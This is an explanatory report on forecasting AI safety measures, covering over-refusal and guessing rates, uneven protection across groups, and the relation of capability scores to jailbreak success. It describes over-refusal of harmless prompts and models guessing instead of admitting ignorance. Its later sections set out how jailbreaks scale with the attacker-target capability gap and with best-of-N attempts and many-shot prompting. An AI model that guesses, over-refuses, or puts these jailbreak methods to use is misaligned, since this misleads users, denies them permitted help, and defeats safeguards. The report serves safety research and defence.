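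Size and age are hard to separate here because the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. Across all the impossible requests combined, the published failure rates have a correlation of about −0.67 with model size. Without the four smallest models, the correlation weakens to −0.39, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2 (671 billion parameters), failed on 53% of requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion).

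Comparisons within model families give mixed results. Qwen2.5-Coder's failure rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, both had a failure rate of 46%. The larger gpt-oss model failed slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no less often on invented names.

Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in results, while differences between models explained 15%. Models also failed more often on requests phrased as internal documentation (64%) than on those phrased as a learner's question (43%). A forecast for one mix of requests may therefore be wrong for another, even if the curve for model size is accurate.

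### Guessing instead of declining

A model should also decline a factual question if it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test from an independent benchmarking firm, measures how often models guess instead:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. In late October 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

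Two models that each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly would look equally good in an accuracy forecast. But if the first has a guessing rate of 4% and the second a rate of 59%, the first gives wrong answers to 16 of the remaining 400 questions and the second to 236.

A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. The most accurate model that month, Claude Fable 5.1, wasn't among the three with the lowest guessing rates.

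The guessing rate can also change sharply between releases. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that it fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model was much more likely to say it didn't know an answer instead of guessing. Accuracy barely changed, at 56% and 55% according to Artificial Analysis, so a curve fitted to earlier models' accuracy could not have predicted the drop.

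Scoring rules give developers a reason to change this threshold. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models guess because most benchmarks reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or no answer scores zero, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer scores minus one instead, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing beats declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

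Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models now gives credit for not guessing. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the knowledge test counts for 10% of the total and not guessing counts for 5%. A developer that cut its model's guessing rate from 59% to 4% without losing accuracy would gain about 2.75 points out of 100.

### Uneven protection across groups

A model can protect some groups of people much better than others, and an average refusal rate can hide this. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models almost 44,000 disguised requests for hateful content about 16 minority groups and measured the defence rate, the share of requests that received a safe reply.

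In the Qwen3 family, the overall defence rate rose from 2% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 32 billion, but not equally for every group. The largest model blocked 31% of requests targeting Black people, compared with 7% of those targeting people with mental disabilities and 8% of those targeting people with physical disabilities. The standard deviation of the defence rate across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. *The Selective Safety Trap*, a conference abstract on the same research, says the disparity grows linearly with the number of parameters.

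Part of this growth is inevitable, because when a model blocks only 2% of attacks overall, the rates for different groups can't be far apart. Using log-odds reduces this problem. On that scale the spread rises from approximately 0.20 to 0.46, so it roughly doubles, whereas in percentage points it grows fifteenfold. Protection in this family did become less even, but by much less than the percentages suggest.

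Larger models don't always defend groups less evenly. Llama-3.2-1B blocked 36% of the attacks, more than twice as many as the largest Qwen3 model, and its standard deviation across groups was slightly smaller, at 5.9 points. Brito and colleagues then trained it with DPO on examples of good refusals, none of which were about Native Americans, but its defence rate for that group still rose from 32% to 73%. Even a small model can therefore extend what it learns about some groups to others. However, the researchers didn't test any harmless prompts, so the model may just have learned to refuse more prompts of every kind.

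Al Hasan and Biswas also report weaker protection for disabled people, but their figures show it clearly only for Airavata. Its harmful compliance rate was 8.99% for prompts about mental disability and 4.22% overall. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate, 0.05%, on prompts about mental disability.

### What a forecaster could fit

None of these studies fitted a curve for refusal and tested it on a larger model. A curve for either error rate alone would be hard to interpret, because developers can change the model's threshold for refusing without changing its size or pretraining compute.

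The audit's Llama models show how misleading such a curve could be. Harmful compliance on OR-Bench rose from 0.30% for Llama-3-8B to 4.36% for Llama-3.3-70B, which looks like inverse scaling. But d′ rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.5, while the threshold moved a long way towards answering. The larger model was probably no worse at recognising harmful requests, only less cautious. (The two models come from different releases, so size may not explain either change.)

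A forecaster could instead adjust every small model to the same over-refusal rate, say 5%, and predict how many harmful requests the next model will fail to refuse at that rate. A rise in d′ from 3 to 3.5 would then cut the failures from about 9% to 3% of harmful requests. System prompts might be enough to make the adjustment, since in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments they moved the threshold without consistently changing d′. The same approach would work for guessing, with the forecaster predicting how many questions a model will answer correctly if it may get only 5% wrong.

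The test also has to be hard enough to distinguish between models. Qwen-2.5-32B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave no unsafe answers to OR-Bench's 655 harmful prompts, so their true rates of unsafe answers could be anything up to about 0.5%, and d′ can't be calculated for either. A forecaster would need more prompts, or harder ones, to find out whether the larger model is better.

Impossible programming tasks may be easier to fit, because models almost never refuse the solvable ones and the threshold is less of a problem. Theoretical impossibilities show the clearest trend with model size. But a forecast for a particular model family would still need several sizes trained the same way, and the gpt-oss pair suggests that the gain from a larger model could be small.

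## Comparing safety scores with a general capability score

Model size is a poor guide to ability when models come from different developers, who train on different data and often keep model sizes secret. A capability score avoids this problem by summarising a model's results on many accuracy benchmarks in one number. Researchers can then check whether models with higher scores are also more robust or better at refusing.

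### Building a capability score

The calculation starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. This invented example has four models and three benchmarks. The fifth column shows the resulting capability score, and the last column, which the calculation doesn't use, shows the share of jailbreak attempts each model resisted.

| Model | Science | Maths | Common sense | Capability score | Jailbreaks resisted |
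|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 60% | −2.1 | 90% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 64% | −0.6 | 70% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 72% | 0.3 | 80% |
| D | 70% | 60% | 76% | 2.4 | 60% |

The researcher first standardises each benchmark column by subtracting the column's average from each result and dividing by the column's standard deviation. The maths column has an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 18.7 points, so model D's 60% becomes 1.6. Without this step, maths would dominate the score because its results vary the most.

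Principal component analysis then finds the weights that spread the models' weighted sums out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.60 for science, 0.55 for maths and 0.58 for common sense. The weighted sum is called the first principal component, and it serves as the capability score. For model D, it is 0.60 × 1.34 + 0.55 × 1.60 + 0.58 × 1.26, or 2.4.

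In this example, the first component explains 91% of the variance in the standardised results, so one number captures most of the differences between the models. It leaves out some details, such as model B beating model C at maths. The score also has no fixed unit. Zero is the average of the models in the table, and adding a fifth model would change the other four scores.

### Predicting other abilities

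Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used these components to make predictions across model families without training any models. They collected benchmark results for 77 base models (models before post-training) from 21 families. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. The researchers interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

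Their method assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. With a single component, it comes down to two equations:

S = θ·ln C + ν

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·S + α

S is the capability score, C is training compute and p is accuracy on some new task. Each family has its own θ and ν, which relate compute to S, but all families share β and α, which relate S to accuracy. A family with better training data can therefore reach a higher S with the same compute, but two models with the same S should do equally well on the new task, even if they come from different families. Researchers can then fit all the families together, which helps because a single family usually has only three to five sizes.

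Ruan and colleagues fitted their three-component curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the accuracy of 30 models trained with more. They chose tasks on which accuracy had seemed to jump suddenly with scale, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute alone. They published the fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The predictions were still accurate, which is strong evidence because nobody could have adjusted the curves to suit the new models.

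They had similar success in predicting how much models gain from writing out their reasoning before answering and how well GPT-4 does on agent tasks. The agent result is weaker evidence, because they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one set of tasks and only GPT-4 on the other.

However, the method needs the target model's benchmark results, so it can't forecast an untrained model unless the developer first predicts its capability score from compute. Ruan and colleagues also predicted performance only on tasks that measure abilities. Robustness and refusal depend heavily on post-training, and neither equation has a term for how a developer trained a model to refuse.

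### Which robustness tests track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) carried out the founding study of how safety benchmarks relate to capability, *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. They calculated capability scores for 26 chat models using the first principal component of results on 12 benchmarks, which explained 70.8% of the variance. The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Larger models didn't always score higher. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model scored 0.93, while the 72-billion-parameter one scored 0.76.

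For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores. In the invented table above, this correlation is −0.8, because the order of the models by jailbreak resistance is almost the reverse of their order by capability. The table below shows the results for robustness, with higher scores always meaning a safer model. (Ren and colleagues write the correlations as percentages, so 0.815 appears as 81.5%.)

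| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions written to fool older language models | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos and rewording | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same, with stronger alterations | 0.458 | 0.485 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Templates collected from real use | −0.314 | −0.152 |
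| TAP | Jailbreaks written by an attacking model | −0.428 | −0.225 |
| GCG | Jailbreaks that add a string of tokens | −0.284 | −0.092 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that image models find hard | 0.979 | not given |
| PGD | Small changes computed from the image model's internals | −0.418 | not given |

The older text tests now mostly measure general ability. AdvGLUE scores had a correlation of 0.655 with capability, compared with 0.617 for the same tasks without the alterations, so the alterations made little difference to the correlation. A developer who can forecast a model's capability could probably forecast its results on ANLI and AdvGLUE too.

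The jailbreak scores correlate only weakly with the general capability score. With 26 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.39 to be statistically significant, and only the TAP correlation meets that threshold. The correlations with compute, which cover 21 models, are weaker still. Neither capability nor compute would be much use for forecasting these jailbreak scores.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

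Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed tests correlate with general capability, while scores on adaptive tests don't. A fixed test gives every model the same items, so items that fooled models in 2019 get easier as models improve. An adaptive attack searches for weak points in the model being tested, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily resist it better.

The image results fit this explanation, since ImageNet-A is fixed and PGD adapts to each model. But Ren and colleagues calculated the two correlations on different models, using ordinary ones for ImageNet-A and adversarially trained ones for PGD. Many of the adversarially trained models are the same few networks trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training tends to raise robustness and lower clean accuracy, so the −0.418 correlation may largely reflect this trade-off.

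The explanation doesn't fit the language results, because the jailbreak tests also used fixed inputs. They were transfer attacks, which reuse prompts made for other models. All six language tests therefore used fixed inputs, but the correlations still split into two groups.

The split more likely comes from what each test counts as a safe result. ANLI and AdvGLUE require a correct answer, which a more capable model is more likely to find. A jailbreak test requires the model not to help, and capability alone does not make a model refuse. Results for 27 base models support this explanation, with correlations between capability and safety scores of −0.79 for both human-written jailbreaks and TAP, and −0.62 for GCG. Base models have had no safety training, so the more capable ones are probably better at carrying out harmful requests. Safety training seems to weaken this relationship in chat models,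 though the amount varies by developer.

The correlation between capability and safe behaviour was also inconsistent for plain harmful requests. It was −0.18 on HarmBench's requests but 0.40 on a set of requests for help with cyberattacks.

### The direction of the jailbreak correlation

The jailbreak results in *Safetywashing* suggest that more capable models are easier to jailbreak, though later researchers have cited them as evidence of the opposite. Ren and colleagues explain in a footnote that they reversed some scores, such as the share of successful attacks, so that higher always means safer. According to the appendix, the jailbreak scores are attack failure rates, so a negative correlation means that more capable models resisted fewer attacks. Under the same convention, the correlation for a test of dangerous knowledge is −0.89, because more capable models know more and so get lower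 safety scores.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that attacks succeeded less often on more capable models, and described this as consistent with Ren and colleagues' results. The two findings conflict, though each may hold for the models and attacks studied. Panfilov and colleagues included newer models and used attacks that respond to the target's replies. Ren and colleagues' correlations are also weak enough that their direction is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval for GCG of −0.62 to +0.14.

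### Agent safety and the choice of metric

Whether a safety test tracks capability can depend on how researchers score it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four agent-safety benchmarks using up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Two ways of scoring the same labels gave very different correlations with MMLU accuracy across 20 models:

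- Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, had a correlation of +0.71.
- Specificity, the share of safe records that it labels correctly, had a correlation of +0.16.

Specificity depends heavily on how readily a model calls something unsafe. Mistral-Nemo correctly labelled 80% of the safe records but, judging by its balanced accuracy, only about 46% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, correctly labelled 61% of the safe records and about 91% of the unsafe ones. Llama-3.1-8B called almost everything unsafe and correctly labelled only 4% of the safe records. Capability may therefore help to predict how well a model tells safe records from unsafe ones (d′ in Gupta and Tanwisuth's terms) but not its threshold for calling a record unsafe.

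R-Judge's official metric, F1, hides this difference. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

The audit also shows how a small sample can produce a false trend. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Across seven models, its safety score had a correlation of −0.64 with R-Judge specificity, which suggested that agents that avoid harmful tasks are worse at recognising safe behaviour. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

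A low harm score on AgentHarm can also come from inability, because an agent that tries a harmful task and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models, had the best safety score.

Wang and colleagues compared three outcomes with a capability score, this time the average of standardised results on MMLU and a graduate-level science test. The score's correlation with success on ordinary agent tasks was +0.60. Its correlation with jailbreak resistance was only +0.08 across 21 models, rising to +0.34 across 41 when they added newer ones. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, weakening to −0.16 across 40 models. Chance could explain either change. The jailbreak correlations are positive, whereas those of Ren and colleagues were negative, so the relationship may differ between generations of models as well as between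 tests.

A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability for jailbreak resistance. After adjusting for capability, differences between seven developers accounted for roughly 57% of the remaining variation. That fits the view that post-training matters most, but each developer contributed only a few models, and the developers also differ in ways other than post-training.

Safety scores on AgentHarm, another test of harmful compliance, predicted jailbreak resistance better than the capability score did. After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance had a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. But the results don't support replacing the capability score with a single safety score, because the median correlation between the benchmarks was only 0.22 and a standard check against random data found no common component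 worth keeping.

### Accuracy and dangerous errors in radiology

A capability score gives each model one number, but a model's safety can change with how people use it. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. The models answered without reference text in one condition and with it in the other five. Clinicians had marked which wrong answers would be high-risk for a patient.

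Documents that clinicians had written for each question raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Accuracy and safety improved together, as wrong answers (down from 26.5% to 5.9%) and high-risk errors both fell by 78%. Adding one distracting sentence to the documents increased high-risk errors by about a third and wrong answers by about 27%. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, which can look like a divergence from safety because a small drop in a high accuracy can be a large proportional rise in errors.

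Accuracy and safety diverged most clearly on dangerous overconfidence, meaning a risky wrong answer that the model gives with at least 80% confidence over repeated tries. Letting models search for documents in several steps, instead of looking them up once, raised both average accuracy and dangerous overconfidence. Compared with working from memory, multi-step search made 18 of the 34 models worse on this measure and 14 better. More accurate models also weren't less confident when they were wrong.

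The condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model family explained 8%. These figures understate how much the model matters. Two of the six conditions used documents whose writers knew the right answer, which no hospital could supply for a new patient. The 8% also excludes differences between models in the same family, including differences in size. Even so, a capability score would give the same forecast under all six conditions, so it would miss the effect of the documents.

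Wind and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, and their questions do not test jailbreak resistance or refusal. The study does show that even an average rate of dangerous errors can hide individual questions that most models get dangerously wrong. More than half of the models made a high-risk error on 15 of the 200 questions, and 33 of the 34 models did so on one of them.

### Why a rank correlation is not a forecast

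A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. In the invented table, model D resisted 60% of jailbreaks. If it had resisted 10%, it would still rank last and the correlation would still be −0.8. A developer therefore can't use the correlation to predict whether a fifth model with a capability score of 3 would resist 55% of jailbreaks or 5%.

A straight line fitted to the actual scores could predict a model's safety score from its capability score, but the prediction would be poor if the correlation were weak. If the linear correlation is r, the line's typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from always guessing the average. With a correlation of −0.43, about as strong as the one for TAP, the error is only 10% smaller than from guessing the average. With a correlation of 0.82, about as strong as the one for ANLI, it is 43% smaller. These figures apply to new models similar to those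 used to fit the line, and errors for a much more capable model could be far larger.

The correlation can also change as researchers add models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between MMLU accuracy and R-Judge specificity across the first nine models they tested, but only 0.16 across all 20. A line fitted to the first nine would probably have predicted the other eleven badly.

Ruan and colleagues fitted capability curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues did this for jailbreaks or refusal. Panfilov and colleagues did fit a curve for jailbreaks, using the difference in capability between the attacker and the target.

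## Predicting jailbreaks from the capability gap between attacker and target

A model that looks robust against a clumsy attacker can look weak against a skilled one, so the target's capability score captures only part of what determines whether a jailbreak succeeds. Panfilov and colleagues scored the capability of both attackers and targets in a study first posted in May 2025 and revised in February 2026. They had language models without safety training try to jailbreak 29 target models, and tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs.

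Each attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 tries per request. Like a human red-teamer, it read the target's replies and changed its approach. Each model's capability score was its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten answer options per question.

More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers' success also correlated with their scores on the social-science questions in MMLU-Pro. The researchers conclude that developers should measure and control their models' ability to persuade and manipulate, because it makes them better attackers.

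### The formula and a worked example

The capability gap δ is the difference between the two scores in log-odds, and the log-odds of attack success are a straight line in δ:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = k·δ + b

The slope k measures how quickly the success rate rises as the attacker becomes more capable relative to the target, and b sets the success rate when the two are equally capable. The reported median values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. At these values, an attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests against a target with the same score as its own. To succeed on half of them, its score must exceed the target's by about 0.46 in log-odds.

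To forecast how well human attackers would do, the researchers gave them a score of 0.898, which has a logit of 2.175. A target that scores 0.80 has a logit of 1.386, so the gap is 0.789. The log-odds of success are 1.73 × 0.789 − 0.79 = 0.575, which converts to an attack success rate (ASR) of 64%. For a target that scores 0.95, the gap is −0.769 and the forecast ASR is 11%. The table shows forecasts for other targets.

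| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap to a human at 0.898 | Forecast ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.33 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.97 | −1.30 | 5% |

From this pattern, Panfilov and colleagues predict that attackers whose abilities stay fixed, such as people, may become ineffective against future models.

The formula also implies that a model can become easier to jailbreak without changing. Suppose a company keeps using a model that scores 0.80. If the best freely available attacker scores 0.70, the forecast ASR is 15%. When someone releases an attacker that scores 0.85, the forecast rises to 45%. A developer who tests the model only before release would miss this increase.

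### Two scores in one gap

The formula predicts success against a given target as the attacker varies. Because the target's score is constant, the gap gives no more information than the attacker's score alone. It is unsurprising that better attackers succeed more often, but such data can show how much more often.

The forecast about human attackers instead holds the attacker fixed and makes the target more capable, so it assumes that raising the target's logit by 1 has the same effect as lowering the attacker's by 1. Comparing targets can test this assumption, but the targets also differ in age, developer and safety training. Developers have generally put more work into safety training as their models have become more capable, so protection that came from the training may be wrongly attributed to capability.

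A developer planning a new model needs to know whether capability or safety training makes a model harder to jailbreak. If capability itself protects, the next model will be harder to jailbreak even with the same safety training. If most of the protection comes from the training, a more capable model with weaker training could be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. Separating the two effects would require testing targets with different MMLU-Pro scores and the same safety training, which the comparisons by parameter count also lacked.

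### A held-out match and four exceptions

Panfilov and colleagues tested their curve on models they had not used to fit it. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family, a set of open models, matched the results for closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This is better evidence than the previous section's studies of jailbreaks and capability scores, and the match is more impressive because the new models came from other developers.

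The test still falls short of the forecasts for benchmark accuracy. Meta and the OLMo team predicted scores from training compute, whereas this method, like that of Ruan and colleagues, needs the target's benchmark score first. The Qwen2.5 curve happened to suit the closed models, but a forecaster has to choose a curve beforehand by deciding which family a new model will resemble.

Four early Llama models were far more robust than the formula predicted, so a wrong choice of curve could cause a large error. For a target that scores 0.30 on MMLU-Pro and an attacker that scores 0.70 (invented figures), the median curve gives an ASR of 89%. A weak model that refuses consistently could have a much lower ASR, and its MMLU-Pro score could not be used to predict this.

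Later Llama releases returned to the trend. The most likely explanation is that the early models had heavier safety training. This fits the refusal audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, in which the later and much larger Llama-3.3-70B refused far fewer harmless prompts than Llama-3-8B. Meta seems to have made its models less cautious over time. If so, the later models may follow the curve because their training became more like other developers'. The curve would then reflect typical safety training as much as capability.

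The exceptions matter less for a single developer. A company that trains all its models to refuse in the same way could estimate its own k and b from its earlier models and use them for the next one. To do this well for robust models, it would need more than 50 requests. If an attack works on five of 50 requests, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 22%.

### Human red-teaming so far

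People were still jailbreaking the leading models at the end of 2025. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the UK's AI Security Institute had succeeded against every model it had tried. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests and throughout a long exchange. This is harder than getting one harmful reply, but the team's experts also had far more time than 25 tries would take.

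Jailbreaking one model took testers about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, estimates that the second took 40 times as much expert effort, and notes that such improvements in robustness apply only to certain models and kinds of request.

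Panfilov and colleagues would expect the cost to rise, but Davies attributes the rise mainly to the money and effort that companies put into safeguards. These include extra training and separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges in a conversation. A classifier can stop an attack without changing the model's MMLU-Pro score.

His best evidence is a comparison within a single model. The same attackers took about five hours to jailbreak it for requests about biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its defences, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The capability gap was the same in both cases, but the biological requests took about 30 times as long.

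Davies also showed results from a public red-teaming competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan AI. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained only 9.7% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Predicting a model's robustness from its GPQA score would reduce the typical error by about 5% compared with always guessing the average. The attackers were all people, so only the targets' scores varied systematically. If the capability gap largely determined success, those scores should have predicted robustness much better. GPQA is a different test from MMLU-Pro, but that is unlikely to explain such a weak relationship.

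The strong version of the forecast that human red-teaming will fade has therefore not come true. The evidence supports the narrower claim that experts take much longer to find jailbreaks where developers have invested in preventing them.

### The human attacker's score

The forecast depends heavily on the 0.898. It equals the original MMLU paper's estimate of human-expert accuracy, and MMLU-Pro is a harder exam. For a target at 0.95, the forecast ASR is 11%, but it would be 5% if the right figure were 0.85 and 20% if it were 0.93.

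An exam score is also an odd measure of a red-teamer's skill. Knowing law, chemistry and economics may help someone write a convincing prompt, but experience with chatbots, patience and a collection of attacks that worked before also help. Among the models, social-science scores were a good sign of attacking skill, so two people with the same average but different social-science scores could differ a lot as attackers.

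Training can widen such differences. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained for red-teaming that succeeded more often than the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of queries to the target.

Human abilities also change in practice. Red-teamers learn from one another and can use AI models to write and test their prompts. Davies said that his team had responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks. A person working with a strong model should probably have a higher score than either alone. The formula may well be accurate for an unaided person with 25 tries but of little use for predicting how often a well-equipped team would succeed.

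### Better attacks and a saturated benchmark

The values of k and b are specific to the attack methods and budget used. A better method would raise the whole curve. If it tripled the odds of success at every gap, the forecast for a human attacking a target at 0.95 would rise from 11% to 26%.

Under the formula, a given attacker's odds of success fall by a factor of about 15 when a target's score rises from 0.80 to 0.95. A new attack method would have to raise the odds by the same factor to cancel this. That is a large improvement, but a new method doesn't have to work equally well against every model, and someone only has to discover it once.

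Another problem is that the gap becomes more sensitive to MMLU-Pro scores as models approach full marks. Raising a target's score from 0.80 to 0.82 changes the gap by 0.13, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 changes it by 0.53. The second change cuts the forecast success rate of a human attacker from 11% to under 5%. A two-point difference near the top could reflect a real improvement, but it could also come from a different prompt format or mistakes in the answer key.

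If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 0.97, and the formula's forecast of the human success rate would never fall below about 5%, however capable models became. Forecasts for the strongest models need a harder benchmark, or a capability score that combines several benchmarks. Either would have a different scale, so a forecaster would have to estimate k and b again.

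### Frontier models in 2026

In attacks on leading models, the attacker is now often weaker than the target, which is the situation the formula was meant for. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used open Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters to attack three of Anthropic's leading models. Its adaptive search succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1.

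The median curve would give rates roughly this low. If the attacker scored 0.75 on MMLU-Pro (an assumed figure), success rates of 5.0% to 8.8% would correspond to targets scoring about 0.88 to 0.91. This is only a loose check, because the study used a different attack budget and counted a success only when four of five judge models agreed. Maple and colleagues found that jailbreaks had a near-zero average effect on the five large models they tested, which also fits the curve, since a 7-billion-parameter model had helped to write those attacks.

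The formula fits the differences between the three Anthropic models much less well. It could explain why Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 if its newer attacker had improved more than the target. But the rise in the search's success rate would require the attacker's odds of answering an MMLU-Pro question correctly to grow by a factor of 1.4 relative to the target's. The rise for persuasive rewording, from 0.4% to 7.6%, would require a factor of 5.6, and the same attacker and target can't have both gaps.

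Different attack methods can have different slopes, so this doesn't refute every version of the formula. But to reconcile the two results, the slope for persuasion would have to be about five times the slope for search. The search also became more successful overall but less successful on child-safety requests, where its success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A stronger attacker should not make a target safer, as Franco points out, so the change in the target's own training probably mattered.

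Part of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 comes from how often they replied. Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56%, and an empty reply always counted as resistance. When the model did reply, the search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. A developer can make a model or its surrounding filters decline more often without making the model more capable, and a formula based on MMLU-Pro would not predict that decision.

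The ASR also does not measure how useful a jailbroken model is to the attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and measured how much the models' performance fell on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Losses were larger on reasoning tasks than on factual recall, and the jailbreak that was strongest against deployed classifiers barely reduced performance.

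A more capable target could therefore be jailbroken less often, as Panfilov and colleagues predict, and still do more harm each time. A developer who forecasts only the attack success rate would count a poor answer from Haiku 4.5 and a good one from Opus 4.6 as equal failures.

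## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

Panfilov and colleagues gave their attackers up to 25 attempts per request. With 1,000 attempts, the same attackers would have succeeded more often against the same targets. Several groups have fitted curves that relate attack success to the attacker's effort instead of the model's size or capability, much as Howe and colleagues did with attack compute for classifiers. For each curve, the model, attack, requests and judge stay the same. A request counts as broken once any attempt produces a harmful reply. The attack success rate (ASR) after k attempts is the share of requests broken by then, and the surviving share is the rest.

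### Power laws in attempts and in examples

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made thousands of attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro. The results roughly followed a power law:

−ln(ASR) = c·k^(−a)

If c is 3 and a is 0.3 (values chosen for illustration), the attack success rate is 5% after one attempt, 47% after 100, 69% after 1,000 and 83% after 10,000. The exponent a was similar for many of the models, while c varied a lot.

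The researchers fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the ASR at 10,000 for text, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Forecasts for 7,200 attempts were off by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. This accuracy is useful: in the illustration above, assuming that the ASR would stay at its 1,000-attempt level would be off by 14 points. However, the forecasts consistently underestimated the ASR for the models with the highest final rates, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

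An attacker can also put more into a single prompt. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, varied the number of in-context examples, which are sample exchanges included in the prompt. Their formula is

average of −ln P = C·n^(−α) + K

where P is the probability of a harmful reply and n is the number of examples. The power law held up to hundreds of examples. On several tasks, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples and worked consistently with 256. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B.

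Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given success rate because α was larger, which is a case of inverse scaling. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, so the attack probably relies on the same skill that lets a model learn a useful task from examples. This could explain why larger models were more vulnerable.

Safety training made the attack harder at the start but did not lower α. If α is 0.5 and K is zero, training that doubles C means an attacker needs four times as many examples, but the attack still works if they fit in the prompt.

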